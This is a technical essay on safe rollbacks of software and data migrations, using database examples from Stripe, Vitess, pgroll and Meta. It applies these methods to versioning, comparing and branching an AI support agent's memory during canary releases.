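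Going back is slightly different, because version 1 can read everything that version 3 wrote. The shop could therefore return from version 3 to version 1 if it switched all its servers at once. A rollback depends on whether the old version can read the new version's data, which is a separate question from whether the new version can read the old version's data. In AWS's example, the old version couldn't read the compressed data that the new version wrote. AWS could have avoided the problem by first releasing a version that could read compressed data but didn't yet write it.

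### One table, two schemas

Writing the code to store everything twice is tedious, and Neon's *Zero downtime schema migrations with pgroll* warns that bugs in hand-written versions can silently corrupt data. Xata's *pgroll*, an open-source tool for PostgreSQL, handles the double writes inside the database. It gives each version of the program its own views, which are virtual tables that the database computes from the real ones. The old and new programs both query a table called `users`, and each gets the columns it needs.

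Farries (2023), in *How pgroll works under the hood*, demonstrates this on a table of 100,000 users, about half of whom have no description. The new schema requires one. When the migration starts, pgroll adds a second description column under a temporary name and fills it using a conversion rule called `up`, which here copies existing descriptions and replaces an empty one with "description for" and the user's name. The database then copies every write from one column to the other, applying `up` to writes from the old program and an opposite rule, `down`, to writes from the new one. Farries then adds a user called Bob, without a description, through the old program's view. Bob's description is empty in that view and "description for Bob" in the new program's view.

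An engineer can remove the new schema with `pgroll rollback` at any point before running `pgroll complete`, which removes the old one. The old program keeps running unaffected. Neon points out that this makes pgroll well suited to canary releases.

A rollback restores the database's structure but not necessarily its contents, although Neon also says that it returns the database to its exact state before the migration. Anything the new program wrote in the meantime has already passed through `down` into the old column, and it stays there. If the new program worked correctly, this is a great advantage over a down migration, because customers keep their data. If it was faulty, the old column also contains its mistakes. Expand-and-contract ensures that the old version can read the data, but not that the data is correct, so the shop's 600 wrong refund periods would survive the rollback.

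### How versions clash over stored data

*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems that run across many machines. In 77 of them (63%), two versions were written with incompatible assumptions about the same data. About 60% of these 77 failures involved stored data, and the rest involved messages between machines. For example, an old version of the cluster manager Mesos saved its state without an ID field. The new version required an ID in every saved file, so the upgrade brought down every worker machine.

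The cases are all failures taken from public bug trackers, so the figures don't show how often upgrades fail. They do suggest that data formats are the main thing to worry about when an upgrade fails.

In 50 of the 77 clashes, one version couldn't parse what the other had written. In the other 27, it parsed the data but interpreted it incorrectly. For instance, when a client of the messaging system Kafka requested the "default" retention time, the newer server treated this as a request that needed no expiry time. The system failed when something later tried to use one.

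Of the 123 failures, 70% had obvious symptoms such as a crash, but a few software clashes are harder to notice. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the Cassandra database that made a query for one row return two after an upgrade. The paper's automated tester found 15 previously unknown data-format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra and two other storage systems, and four lost or corrupted data.

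A common defence is to store a version number with the data. *Evolving NoSQL Databases Without Downtime* (2015) describes KVolve, a system that attaches a version tag to every stored item. When a program reads an item with an old tag, KVolve converts it with a function an engineer wrote for that change. If the item is several versions behind, KVolve applies several functions in turn. A memory store can tag its records just as easily, but the conversion function is hard to write because no fixed rule turns one agent's free-form notes into another's.

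### When the reader is a language model

A language model can use "Ana Lopez", "Lopez, Ana" or "first name Ana, last name Lopez" without any conversion, so it can handle many changes that would break an ordinary program. But the same flexibility means that a harmful change causes no error. Suppose the shop's stable version writes "refund 30" when it has promised a customer a $30 refund, and the canary version starts writing "refund 30" to mean a 30-day refund period. After a rollback, the stable version reads the canary's note and offers the customer $30. The Kafka bug was similar, but it caused a crash.

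*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) measures what happens when one model takes over another's memory. The two models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Goyal and Ray scripted 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions about facts, changes over time, contradictions, aliases and relations that take several steps to work out. The answers were random codes, so the models couldn't know them from training and a program could mark them exactly.

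Goyal and Ray compared four ways of storing a history. The first kept the full transcript. The second cut the transcript into chunks and used a vector index to fetch the eight most similar to each question. In the third, a model condensed the history into free-form notes of at most 128 kibibytes. In the fourth, a model filled in the slots of a fixed schema, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a value. Only the notes and the schema entries depend on the model that wrote them, so for those Goyal and Ray had each model answer questions from its own memory and from the other's.

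| Format | Model answering | From its own memory | From the other model's memory | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.28 |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.11 |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.02 |

With the fixed schema, it made almost no difference which model did the writing. With notes it made a large difference, and both models did better with Qwen's, probably because Qwen wrote better notes. In an earlier calibration, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence the questions required, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more space.

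This suggests that a new reader's errors don't come mainly from misreading unfamiliar notes. Goyal and Ray traced the errors by giving each model first the right stored note and then the original event. About 80% of the accuracy lost with notes came from what the writer had left out or damaged, and 6% came from searching. Rewriting Llama's notes in Qwen's style lowered accuracy by about one point. A misreading like the one with "refund 30" is possible, but missing or damaged facts did far more harm in this experiment.

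Llama scored 71% and Qwen 91% with the full transcript, and the fixed schema did even better. This is partly because Goyal and Ray built the schema from the fields of the scripted events, so it had a slot for the information needed to answer the questions. Real customers mention things that nobody has made a slot for. The models also searched the fixed-schema store differently from the notes, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of format.

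Still, the result suggests putting the most important facts into fixed fields. If the shop's agent had to record refund periods as a number of days, the engineers could find every wrong one by searching for values other than 30, without having to guess wordings like "two months" or "plenty of time left".

### An index that is half converted

A vector index can also mix vectors (lists of numbers) computed by two versions of an embedding model. Vectors from different embedding models aren't comparable, even if they have the same length. Goyal and Ray replaced version 1.0 of the model bge-large-en with version 1.5. Both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the index accepts a mixture without any error.

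Converting the whole index raised accuracy on the chunked transcripts from 42.6% to 54.5%, a gain of 11.90 points. Converting half of it raised accuracy by only 4.96 points. That is still an improvement on the old index, so Goyal and Ray seem to overstate the problem a little when they treat it as a serious failure of retrieval. Half of the full gain would have been 5.95 points. By this rough estimate, most of the shortfall came from the unconverted half, and mixing old and new embeddings reduced the gain by about one point. The reduction might be much larger with two less similar embedding models.

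Goyal and Ray advise building a complete second index and switching to it when it's ready, which is expand-and-contract under another name. To allow a rollback, the team would also have to keep adding new records to the old index after the switch. Otherwise the old version would come back to an index missing every record added since the release. Keeping two such structures in sync is the problem of dual writes.

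### Repair with and without the raw history

The researchers then tried to repair the memory a model had inherited. A repair counted as a success if the new model reached 90% of the accuracy it had with memory built for it from scratch. The table shows how many of the 48 histories met this target at any of three budgets.

| Repair | Qwen repairs what Llama wrote | Llama repairs what Qwen wrote |
|---|---|---|
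| Notes, rebuilt from the raw history | 34 | 0 |
| Notes, rewritten from the notes alone | 0 | 0 |
| Chunks, with a new vector index | 48 | 48 |
| Fixed schema, rebuilt | 48 | 48 |

Rewriting the notes from the notes alone never worked, because a model can't restore a fact that the notes don't contain. With the raw history, Qwen succeeded in 34 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama failed in all 48 because it reached its output limit before finishing. A higher limit might have changed that, so Llama's result is weak evidence about raw histories in general, but it does show that a team should test its repair before relying on it. Llama also scored higher with Qwen's notes than with its own, so it probably had nothing to gain from a repair.

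Building a new vector index cost about $0.013 per history and always worked, because the chunks keep the original text. Unlike old notes, an old index is therefore cheap to replace as long as the text survives.

### Testing the way back

Suppose the shop's stable version runs on Qwen and its canary version on Llama. Before the release, the team tests whether Llama can use Qwen's notes and finds that it scores about 10 points higher with them than with its own. The canary version then turns out to be faulty, and the shop rolls back to the stable version. Qwen now has to read Llama's notes, which the team did not test it on and which lower its score by 13 points.

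Averaging the two directions would have hidden the problem, because the gain in one cancelled the loss in the other. For the same reason, two of Goyal and Ray's predictions failed. They had expected notes to lose more than five points on average after a swap, and to lose at least five points more than the fixed schema. Their other two planned tests succeeded. A full conversion of the index beat a half conversion by 6.95 points, and repairs from the raw history beat repairs from the notes by 8.90.

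The loss after a real rollback depends on how much the newer version wrote. In the shop's two-day test, the canary version wrote only 5% of the new records, and the stable version had written all the older ones. If the shop had promoted the canary version and found the fault three months later, that version would have written far more of the memory.

A rollback test needs a copy of the store with the new version's records in it, the old version of the agent, and questions with known answers. Goyal and Ray tried a short version with 20 questions per history. Its scores tracked the full scores fairly well but were off by about 10 points on average, so a 13-point loss would barely stand out from the error. A test this short can catch an obviously bad release, but it can't show that a rollback is safe.

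The team also has to decide which old version to test. Testing each version against the next would have exposed more than 80% of the software failures that Zhang and colleagues studied. But AWS advises returning to a known-good version, which may be several releases old, and nobody seems to have measured how well an agent handles notes written by a version that much newer.

The numbers may not carry over to other agents. Both models are small, as in the ChronoMem tests. The losses came mainly from information the models left out of their notes, and a stronger model would probably leave out less. The histories were scripted and short enough for both models to read whole. Goyal and Ray also had to relax one of their standards, because no note-writing method kept the 90% of the evidence they had planned to require. Most importantly for a rollback, they changed the model, not the prompt, and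 neither model was faulty. Their results cover gaps in memory, but a faulty version also adds false records.

### Adding without overwriting

Agents can use the part of expand-and-contract that adds new material without changing the old. A new version of the agent writes to new fields, or to its own namespace (a separately named part of the store), and doesn't edit the records that the old version reads. The team keeps the raw conversations until it has settled on the new version.

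If the canary version had put its merged note, "prefers email", in a separate namespace, the customer's original request for phone calls about delays would have survived a rollback. The backfill should also start from the raw conversations where possible, because converting the old notes would carry over every gap in them. There is no equivalent of Prisma's query to confirm that the backfill is complete, so someone has to check a sample of the new notes against the conversations.

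Storing the conversations costs less than processing them. If a conversation takes up 10 kilobytes, the shop's 20,000 conversations a day come to 200 megabytes, or 6 gigabytes a month. At $0.76 per history, processing 2,000 customers' histories to rebuild their notes would cost about $1,500, although most would be much shorter than those in the experiment.

Privacy is harder to deal with because raw conversations contain addresses, complaints and perhaps medical details that the agent had no reason to put in its notes. When a customer asks the shop to delete something, the shop has to remove it from the old records, the new records, the conversations and every vector index. Goyal and Ray recommend an encrypted copy with limited access and a clear schedule for deletion. The schedule matters because, as Hodgson found with databases, teams tend to put off the last step, which here would mean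 keeping customers' conversations indefinitely. But a short schedule gives the shop less time to discover faults that it needs the conversations to repair.

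## Dual writes, shadow tables and reverse replication

An expand-and-contract change can be safely rolled back only if the old and new structures stay in agreement while customers keep editing their data. This is fairly easy within one table, because a single write can fill `name`, `first_name` and `last_name` together. It is harder when the new structure is a separate table or a different database. The most obvious method is the dual write, in which the program records each change in both places.

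### Two migrations at Stripe

The payments company Stripe has published accounts of two large migrations that used dual writes. Heaton (2015), in *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe*, describes how engineers moved legally required details about each merchant, such as a business name and tax number, from two old tables to a new one called LegalEntity. They first changed the program so that saving these details in an old table also saved them in the new one. If someone set a merchant's `owner_first_name` to Barry, `first_name` in the new table became Barry too. After a few days they checked that the tables agreed, backfilled the existing merchants, and checked again.

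Next they switched reads to the new table with a feature flag, a setting that changes a program's behaviour immediately, without a new release. The program still wrote to both tables, so the engineers could turn the flag off and return to old tables that were up to date. They waited several more days before deleting the old columns. Much of the remaining work was finding code that still used the old field names. Heaton's team logged every such use and removed the last of the connecting code after two to seven days with no new log entries.

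Jacqueline Xu described the second migration, at Stripe, in a 2017 post called "Online migrations at scale". The change let a customer have several subscriptions instead of one and, by Stripe's account, affected hundreds of millions of subscription objects. Willison (2023) summarises the four steps as writing to both tables, moving the reads, moving the writes and removing the obsolete data. According to danielavornic's *4-Phase Migrations (Dual Writing)*, the program read from both tables for a time and alerted engineers if the results differed. When Stripe moved the writes, it reversed their order, so each change went to the new table first and then to the old one.

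Stripe used a tool from GitHub to make the comparison. *Scientist* (2015) explains that the tool runs the old and new code on the same request, in random order, and records any difference. It returns only the old code's result, so a bug in the new code doesn't reach the user. A mismatch usually means that the new code is wrong, but sometimes the fault is in the old code or the data. GitHub uses the tool only for code that reads data. If the new code also wrote to the same database, the experiment would change the live system.

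### How two stores drift apart

Kleppmann (2015) argues in *Using logs to build a solid data infrastructure* that dual writes are a bad idea for two reasons. The first is that one write can succeed while the other fails. Suppose a program adds a message to someone's inbox, then crashes before adding one to the count of unread messages. The count stays wrong until someone recalculates it. A transaction can prevent this within a single database, but two separate databases often can't share a transaction, so the program itself has to clean up after a half-finished change.

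The second problem can arise even when every write succeeds. Suppose Ana changes her phone number to A on the shop's website while an employee changes it to B. The program writes each change first to the old store and then to the new one.

| Order of events | Number in the old store | Number in the new store |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's change reaches the old store | A | (previous number) |
| The employee's change reaches the old store | B | (previous number) |
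| The employee's change reaches the new store | B | B |
| Ana's change reaches the new store | B | A |

The stores will disagree until somebody changes the number again. No error occurs, and Kleppmann suggests that a team might not notice until six months later, with no idea how it happened. Stripe's comparisons guarded against this, but mismatches are hard to find while the data keeps changing.

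Kleppmann's solution is to write each change only to a log, which keeps all changes in a fixed order. A separate program, here called a replicator, reads the log from the beginning and applies each change to a store. Each store has its own replicator, and all the replicators apply the changes in the same order, so Ana's phone number ends up the same everywhere. Each replicator also saves its position in the log, so if it stops after entry 300, it can restart at entry 301 without missing a change.

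A replicator might crash after applying entry 301 but before saving its position, and then apply the same entry twice. This is harmless if the entry is "set the number to B", but not if it is "add one to the count". A replicated store also lags a little behind the log, so a customer who saves a new address and immediately reloads the page may see the old one. For this reason Kleppmann recommends having programs write to an ordinary database and taking the log from that database, a method known as change data capture. Kleppmann, Beresford and Svingen (2019), in *Online Event Processing*, report that large applications had increasingly used such logs to manage data.

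### Building a shadow table

Engineers use the same kind of log to change the structure of a large table without taking the site offline. *Behind the scenes* (Guevara and Noach) gives the example of removing the `title` column from a table of users.

1. The tool creates an empty copy of the table, the shadow table, with the same columns.
2. It removes `title` from the shadow table. This is quick because the table has no rows yet.
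3. It copies the rows across in batches. Between batches it reads the log and applies any changes that users have made to rows it has already copied.
4. When the tables agree, it holds back new writes for a moment, notes the position in the log and swaps the two tables' names. This is the cut-over. The program then carries on using a table called `users`, which no longer has a `title` column.

In step 3 the tool can skip changes to rows it hasn't copied yet, because it will copy their latest contents when it reaches them. Before each batch it takes a snapshot at a known log position, so it can identify which changes the batch already contains.

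GitHub's *gh-ost*, a tool for MySQL databases, can rehearse all this on a replica, which is a server that only copies the main one. GitHub recommends doing so continuously. It runs trial migrations of all its production tables, one after another, and compares checksums at the end. A checksum is a short number computed from the data, and tables with different contents almost certainly have different checksums.

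### Keeping the old table alive

Right after the cut-over, the old table still contains every row and every title, but it goes out of date with the next write unless something keeps updating it. Vitess, open-source software for running MySQL across many servers, keeps the old table current by copying new writes back into it, which is called reverse replication. PlanetScale, a company that sells databases running on Vitess, does the same. *Revertible, Recoverable Schema Migrations in Vitess* (Noach, 2021) presents reverse replication as a way for a program to return to its original servers after its tables have moved to another group.

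Suppose the shop removes the `gift_wrap` column from its orders table, with the cut-over at 14:00. At 14:05 a customer changes the address on order 608, and at 14:10 order 610 comes in. At 14:20 someone discovers that the packing department still needs the column, and an engineer reverts the migration.

| Order | At 13:59 | At 14:19 | After the revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 608 | 12 Mill Lane, gift wrap: yes | 9 High Street | 9 High Street, gift wrap: yes |
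| 610 | (no order yet) | 4 Park Road | 4 Park Road, gift wrap: (empty) |

Order 610 survives, and so does the new address on order 608. The shop also gets back the gift-wrap request on order 608 because the old table still stored it. A down migration would have lost that request. Order 610 has an empty `gift_wrap` field because the column didn't exist when the customer placed the order. If `gift_wrap` had required a value and had no default, PlanetScale's revert would have failed because order 610 had no value to put there.

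A revert can also fail because the new table contains data that doesn't fit in the old one. An ordinary MySQL integer column stores numbers up to 2,147,483,647. Suppose the shop is about to run out of order numbers and changes the column to a larger type. The old table can't store order number 2,147,483,648 when it comes in. Vitess' *Revertible migrations* gives this kind of change as an example of a revert that may fail, along with removing a uniqueness rule and then adding a duplicate value. Whether a revert will work depends on what users have entered since the cut-over, so Vitess can't guarantee it in advance.

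If the migration added a column, however, the revert goes ahead and deletes the data in it. PlanetScale's *Deploy requests* states this. Vitess describes its reverts as losing no data added since the migration, which is too broad, because they keep only data that the old structure has a place for.

The two systems also do the copying at different times. PlanetScale updates the old table continuously, so a revert only has to swap the names again. According to its documentation, Vitess saves the log position at cut-over and applies the later changes only when an engineer requests a revert. Vitess allows reverts for 24 hours after a migration, and only of the latest migration on each table. PlanetScale allows them for 30 minutes, and doesn't allow them if the engineer chose its faster "instant" method. The shop's two-day canary test would have outlasted both limits.

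In November 2025, GitHub added an experimental revert to gh-ost that, like Vitess's, saves the log position at cut-over and later brings the old table up to date from there. Guevara and Noach's description of Vitess's method as unique among such tools is therefore no longer quite accurate.

### Copying in both directions

Stripe later built reverse replication into DocDB, the database service behind its payments. DocDB is divided into more than 2,000 shards, each a group of servers that stores one part of the data. Stripe often has to move data between shards, for example to split one that has grown too large. It loads a snapshot onto the target shard, copies later writes from the log, and compares snapshots of the two shards. It also copies writes from the target back to the source, so that it can return traffic there if the target has problems.

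Copying in both directions could create an endless loop, in which a write goes from source to target, appears in the target's log, and returns to the source as if it were new. Stripe's replicator therefore tags every write it makes and skips tagged writes when it reads the log.

The switch itself relies on version numbers. Programs at Stripe reach the database through proxy servers, which look up the right shard and attach a version number to each request. Morzaria, in *Stripe’s Docdb*, explains the sequence:

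1. A coordinating program confirms that the target has caught up with the source.
2. It raises the version number on the source shard, which then rejects every request carrying the old number.
3. It waits until the last accepted writes have reached the target.
4. It publishes the new route and version number, and the proxy servers start sending requests to the target.

This takes at most two seconds, and requests that failed in the meantime succeed when the programs retry them. Some of the hundreds of proxy servers receive the new route later than others, but the source shard rejects any request that still follows the old one. Only one of the two shards accepts customers' writes at any moment, so the conflict over Ana's phone number can't happen. When engineers are satisfied with the move, they stop the copying and delete the data on the source shard.

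Stripe moved 1.5 petabytes this way in 2023. It also uses the system to upgrade MongoDB, the database software that DocDB is built on, and can return to the old version quickly if the new one has a serious bug.

### When the new writes are the problem

In all these cases the data was good, though the structure or the servers may have been at fault. Order 610 was a real order, and losing it would have been a second mistake. In the shop agent's memory, by contrast, the structure worked as before, and the problem was what the canary version wrote there.

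Suppose the shop had given the canary version its own store and copied every new record back into the stable version's store, as PlanetScale does with rows. After the rollback, the stable version would have all 6,000 of the canary's records, including the 600 with wrong refund periods. Because reverse replication is continuous, the two stores would act like one shared store with a short delay, so the stable version could also have read the wrong records during the test and written its own 200 records based on them.

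Without the copying, the stable version would receive neither the 600 wrong records nor the 5,400 good ones. A replicator can't filter out the wrong ones, because a wrong refund period fits the old structure as well as a right one.

Reverse replication still makes sense for some agent releases. If a company moves its agent's memory to a new storage product that turns out to be slow, the company should keep everything the agent has learned since the move. The same may be true if a new version of the agent wrote accurate notes but was rude to customers. The team often won't know which kind of failure it has until someone investigates. It would therefore be sensible to log the canary's writes and decide later whether to copy them, instead of copying them as they arrive.

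DocDB's version numbers would also be useful after a faulty release. If each write carried the agent's version number, the store could reject any of the canary's records that arrived after the rollback. The shop would have to skip Stripe's third step, though, because that step waits for the last writes to arrive so that they are kept, and the shop wants to reject them.

### Running both versions on the same source

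Meta (2026) kept an old system ready without copying the new system's output into it. The old system copied several petabytes of data a day from Meta's main databases into a data warehouse for analysis, and replacing it involved tens of thousands of separate jobs. In the first phase, which Meta calls the shadow phase, the new system read the same source as the old one but wrote to a separate table. Meta compared row counts and checksums and investigated any difference.

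In the next phase, called "reverse shadow", the new system wrote to the table that people used, while the old system kept reading the source and writing its own results to the separate table. The old system never used the new one's output, so its results didn't contain any mistakes the new system made.

Meta built each day's table from an earlier table plus the latest changes, so an error in one day's data passed into the next. When a comparison found a problem, the system marked that day's data as bad. If the bad data was a set of changes, the system stopped adding new data and alerted an engineer. If it was a full table, the system went back to an older one and applied more sets of changes to it. Engineers could later look up the marked data and backfill it from the source. Unlike a revert at PlanetScale, a rollback at Meta therefore included discarding bad data.

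A similar arrangement could work for agent memory, though this design is an inference from these database practices, not a documented deployment. Each customer would talk to only one version of the agent. After the conversation, the software would add the transcript to a log, and the memory extraction processes of both versions would read it and write notes to separate stores. Kleppmann suggests something similar for databases, where a team can build an experimental view of its data from the log and discard it if the result is poor. If the canary version failed, the shop would delete its store. The stable version's store would already contain notes on all 40,000 conversations from the two days, including the 2,000 that the canary handled.

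The main cost is a second model run for each conversation that both versions process. The shop could keep the stable version's memory complete by running that version's extraction process on the canary's 2,000 conversations too, which would add 5% to its extraction costs. The cost rises after promotion, when the old version would have to process all 20,000 conversations a day to stay ready for a rollback. At one cent per extraction, this would cost $200 a day, or $6,000 for a month. The shop would also have to store two sets of notes about every customer.

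Only the extraction can run twice. A customer answers only one agent, so the other version can't hold its own conversation, and a second agent with working tools might issue the same refund again. GitHub's rule against testing code that has side effects also applies here.

### Comparing two sets of notes

Meta could compare checksums because both systems were supposed to produce identical tables, but two notes that a language model writes about the same thing almost never match word for word, even when both are right.

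| Stable version's note | Canary version's note | Same wording? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call Ana if an order is late | Ana wants a phone call about delays | No | Yes |
| Refunds are open for 30 days | Refunds are open for 60 days | Almost | No |

Checksums would differ in both rows. A text-similarity measure might do worse and pass the second row, because only one number has changed. Comparing record counts doesn't help much either, since one version may put in a single note what the other splits into three.

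The shop could compare particular facts instead. If both versions had to write the refund period in a fixed field, an ordinary program could compare the numbers. For everything else, the shop could give the same agent each memory store in turn, ask it questions such as "How should we tell Ana about a delay?", and compare the answers. This requires more model runs, and someone has to write the questions. It can also miss a false note that none of the questions touch.

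The same extraction process may write different notes if it reads a conversation twice. The shop should therefore run the stable version twice on some conversations to measure how often its notes differ. If they differ in 4% of cases, and the canary version's notes differ from the stable version's in 5%, the canary has probably not changed much, but a difference of 30% would need an explanation.

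A mismatch between what the old and new versions write doesn't show which one is right. This is a small problem in a database migration, because the new table should match the old one and every mismatch needs fixing. But a company releases a new agent version because it wants the agent to behave differently. If the new version remembers that a customer is allergic to wool and the old one missed it, the mismatch is an improvement. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the mismatches and check them against the transcripts.

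If no conversation produced more than one wrong refund period, the shop's 600 wrong records came from 600 of the canary's 2,000 conversations, or 30%. A sample of 50 would contain about 15 of those conversations. If the fault was in the canary's extraction process, the stable version's notes would have 30 days where the canary's had 60, and the shop could find the problem on the first morning.

The comparison would fail if the canary version had told customers about the 60 days during the conversation. Neither of Meta's systems could change the source that both were reading, but the agent's own replies are part of the transcript. The stable version's extraction process would read the canary's false statement and might well record it as fact. Both stores would then contain the same error, and the comparison would show no difference.

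The shop could reduce this risk by taking refund periods only from its official policy, never from conversations. But it should still record the canary's answers, because a customer who heard "60 days" will expect 60 days. A note such as "on Tuesday the agent told Ana that she had 60 days" would be true whichever version wrote it.

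## Isolating a canary agent's writes until it is promoted

Every method so far repairs a store that already contains the canary version's mistakes. The shop can avoid much of that work by keeping the canary's records away from the stable version until it decides whether to promote the canary. To do this it needs a branch, which is an isolated, writable view of the store that shares unchanged data with its parent. Developers have long kept unfinished code in branches, and several databases now offer branches for data.

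### How a branch of the memory works

The procedure has five steps, with T as the moment the test starts.

1. At time T, the shop creates a branch of the shared memory store. The branch has no records of its own yet.
2. When the canary version needs a record, the software looks in the branch first. If the branch has no entry for that record, the software fetches it from the shared store.
3. The canary writes only to the branch.
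4. The stable version reads and writes only the shared store.
5. If the shop promotes the canary, it merges the branch into the shared store. If the canary fails, the shop deletes the branch.

Suppose the canary condenses two of Ana's preferences into one, as in the earlier example.

| Record | Shared store | Canary's branch | What the canary reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Ana wants receipts by email | Ana prefers email | Ana prefers email |
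| 72 | Ana wants a phone call about delays | (deletion marker) | (nothing) |
| 73 | Ana takes shoe size 38 | (no entry) | Ana takes shoe size 38 |

If the shop deletes the branch, Ana still gets her phone calls, because record 72 never left the shared store. Without the deletion marker, the software would find no entry for record 72 in the branch and would fetch the deleted record from the shared store. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses such markers in BranchFS, a file system with branches for AI agents.

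Step 2 is harder when agents find memories by similarity rather than by record number, as they usually do. The software has to search both the branch and the shared store, then remove the shared records that the branch has replaced or deleted before ranking the rest. If it doesn't remove them, the canary gets both "prefers email" and "wants a phone call about delays".

Creating a branch can take very little work. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a database that runs in a web browser and is meant partly as memory for agents. It keeps every version of every row in a log, with the time of each write. Creating a branch only records the current time, and the branch contains the main data as of that time plus its own writes. Zhang's tests created, merged and dropped thousands of branches without an error, but they didn't involve an agent. The preview version also can't save anything to disk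 while a branch exists, so closing the browser tab during a two-day canary test would lose the new records from both versions of the agent.

Zhang's design fixes the canary's view of the main data at T. This keeps the data constant during the test, but the canary misses anything the stable version records after T, such as a customer's new address. The canary could instead read the current shared store. This is probably better for a support agent, although the canary may then combine its own old conclusions with newer facts.

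Isolation also makes rollback simpler. The stable version never stops running, so a rollback doesn't create the untested mixture of old and new parts that tianpan.co calls a chimera. The shop sends the canary's 5% of customers to the combination of prompt, tools and memory that the other 95% already use.

### Four ways to keep the writes apart

Instead of using a database with branches, the shop could stop the canary from writing, tag the canary's records, or give it separate data stores for certain customers.

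Forbidding writes is the easiest option. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can attach a memory store to an agent as read-only, and the system then rejects any attempt to write to it, so nothing can leak through the store. But a customer who explains a problem to the canary one day has to explain it again the next, and the test doesn't cover how the canary writes memories. If the canary's only fault were that it told customers 30 days but recorded 60 in memory, a read-only test would miss it, and the fault would appear after promotion.

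The shop could instead let the canary write to the shared store and tag each record with the version that wrote it. If the shop uses the tag only to clean up afterwards, it can delete the canary's 6,000 records, 600 bad and 5,400 good. The 200 wrong records that the stable version derived from the canary's records have the stable version's tag, so they stay. If the stable version's searches exclude the canary's records from the start, it never writes those 200.

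Every program that reads the store needs this filter, including the background process that merges records and any other agent with access. The filter also has to run before the search picks its results. If a search fetches the eight closest records and then removes five that came from the canary, the stable version gets only three, even though more of its own records might have been useful. The canary must also add new records rather than edit old ones, because hiding an edited record also hides its earlier contents.

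The shop could also pin each customer to one version. For example, it could send customers whose numbers end in 00 to 04 to the canary and give it a copy of their records. The canary's notes about these customers then stay in their stores. Notes that concern everyone, such as "the courier doesn't deliver to the islands on Fridays", need separate treatment. Anthropic suggests a read-only store for the whole organization and a writable one for each user, which would suit this.

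A branch covers both kinds of notes and doesn't depend on filters. Most branching systems use copy-on-write, which copies a piece of data only when it is changed, so the shop wouldn't have to duplicate the whole memory store. But most memory software doesn't support branches.

| Method | Wrong records left | Good records lost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store, deletion by tag afterwards | 200 | 5,400 | The stable version reads wrong records during the test |
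| Canary that can't write | 0 | 5,400, never written | The test doesn't cover writing |
| Tags, with a filter on every read | 0 | 5,400 | One forgotten filter causes a leak |
| Pinned customers, separate stores | 0 | 5,400 | Notes about everyone need their own rule |
| Copy-on-write branch | 0 | 5,400 | Few memory stores support it |

The good records are lost in every case, unless the shop rebuilds them from the canary's transcripts.

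The zeros hold only if errors spread through the store alone. A customer who heard "60 days" from the canary can mention it to the stable version, which may record it as a fact. Pinning prevents this during the test but not after a rollback, when the canary's customers move to the stable version. The raw conversation history can also pass on the error, so the shop should keep that history in the branch with the notes and not let the stable version continue a conversation that the canary started.

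Pinning and branching work well together because pinned customers deal with only one version during the test, while the branch isolates the canary's writes to notes that don't belong to any one customer.

### Merging the branch on promotion

If the test goes well, the shop has to combine two sets of records that have both changed since T. Version-control software does this by comparing the copy of each item at the fork with the current copy on each side. If only one side has changed, it takes that side's copy. If both have changed in different ways, it stops and reports a conflict.

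| Record | At T | Shared store now | Branch now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's address | 5 Hill Road | 8 Dock Street | 5 Hill Road | 8 Dock Street |
| Dev's allergies | (no record) | (no record) | Wool | Wool |
| Carla's preferred contact | Email | Phone | Text message | Conflict |

The shop can't simply replace the shared store with the canary's copy, because Ben's row would revert to his old address and his next parcel would go there.

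Carla asked the stable version for phone calls on Monday and the canary for text messages on Tuesday, so the software should keep the later request. It has to compare when the conversations took place, because a slow background process might have written Monday's record after Tuesday's. This kind of conflict arises only if a customer talks to both versions. If 100 of the canary's 2,000 customers did so, with about three records each, the shop would have at most about 300 conflicts to settle. Pinning each customer to one version would have prevented these conflicts.

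Before merging, the shop can rebase the branch, which moves its starting point from T to the present. Zeta-Lite has a command for this. The canary then reads the current shared store together with its own records, and the shop can test the combination before any other agent depends on it. However, rebasing doesn't revise conclusions the canary drew from old data. Suppose it had used Ben's old address to write "Ben lives near the shop and can collect parcels". Only the canary wrote that record, so the merge reports no conflict, and the shared store then contains both the note and Ben's new address across town.

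*When Two Branches Remember Differently*, by the developer of Memoir, a memory tool modelled on version control, gives an example of this kind of problem. One branch records vim as the user's editor for Python, and another records emacs under "tools". Memoir merges both notes without reporting a conflict because they are stored in different places. What the agent does afterwards depends on which note a search happens to find. The developer calls this the biggest gap in Memoir's merging and plans to have a language model point out such contradictions for the user to resolve.

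Who should settle a conflict depends on the kind of record. Carla should decide how the shop contacts her, and her latest statement is a good guide to that. The refund period should come from the shop's policy, not from her or the canary. A rule can handle both cases if each record includes its source. Someone has to review the conflicts the rule can't settle, and Memoir's developer says that choosing memory by memory works for five memories but not for 200. Reading all 6,000 of the canary's records at 20 seconds each would take more than 33 hours.

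*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that the company Bauplan uses to manage large tables for data analysis. Agents work on branches, and their changes can reach the main tables through a merge that a person has approved. Customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, 95% of them in less than about 80 milliseconds each. The system reports only about ten conflicts per 100,000 attempted merges, because programs generate the tables, and a conflict occurs only when two people or agents change the same program at once. Agent memory has no such programs, so the shop shouldn't expect so few conflicts. Even at Bauplan, Sheng and colleagues expect human checking to become the bottleneck as agents produce more.

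A merge without conflicts can still add false records. Most of the canary's wrong refund periods are in new records, which don't conflict with anything, so a merge would add all 600. A branch gives the shop time to find the errors, but someone still has to check the notes before promotion.

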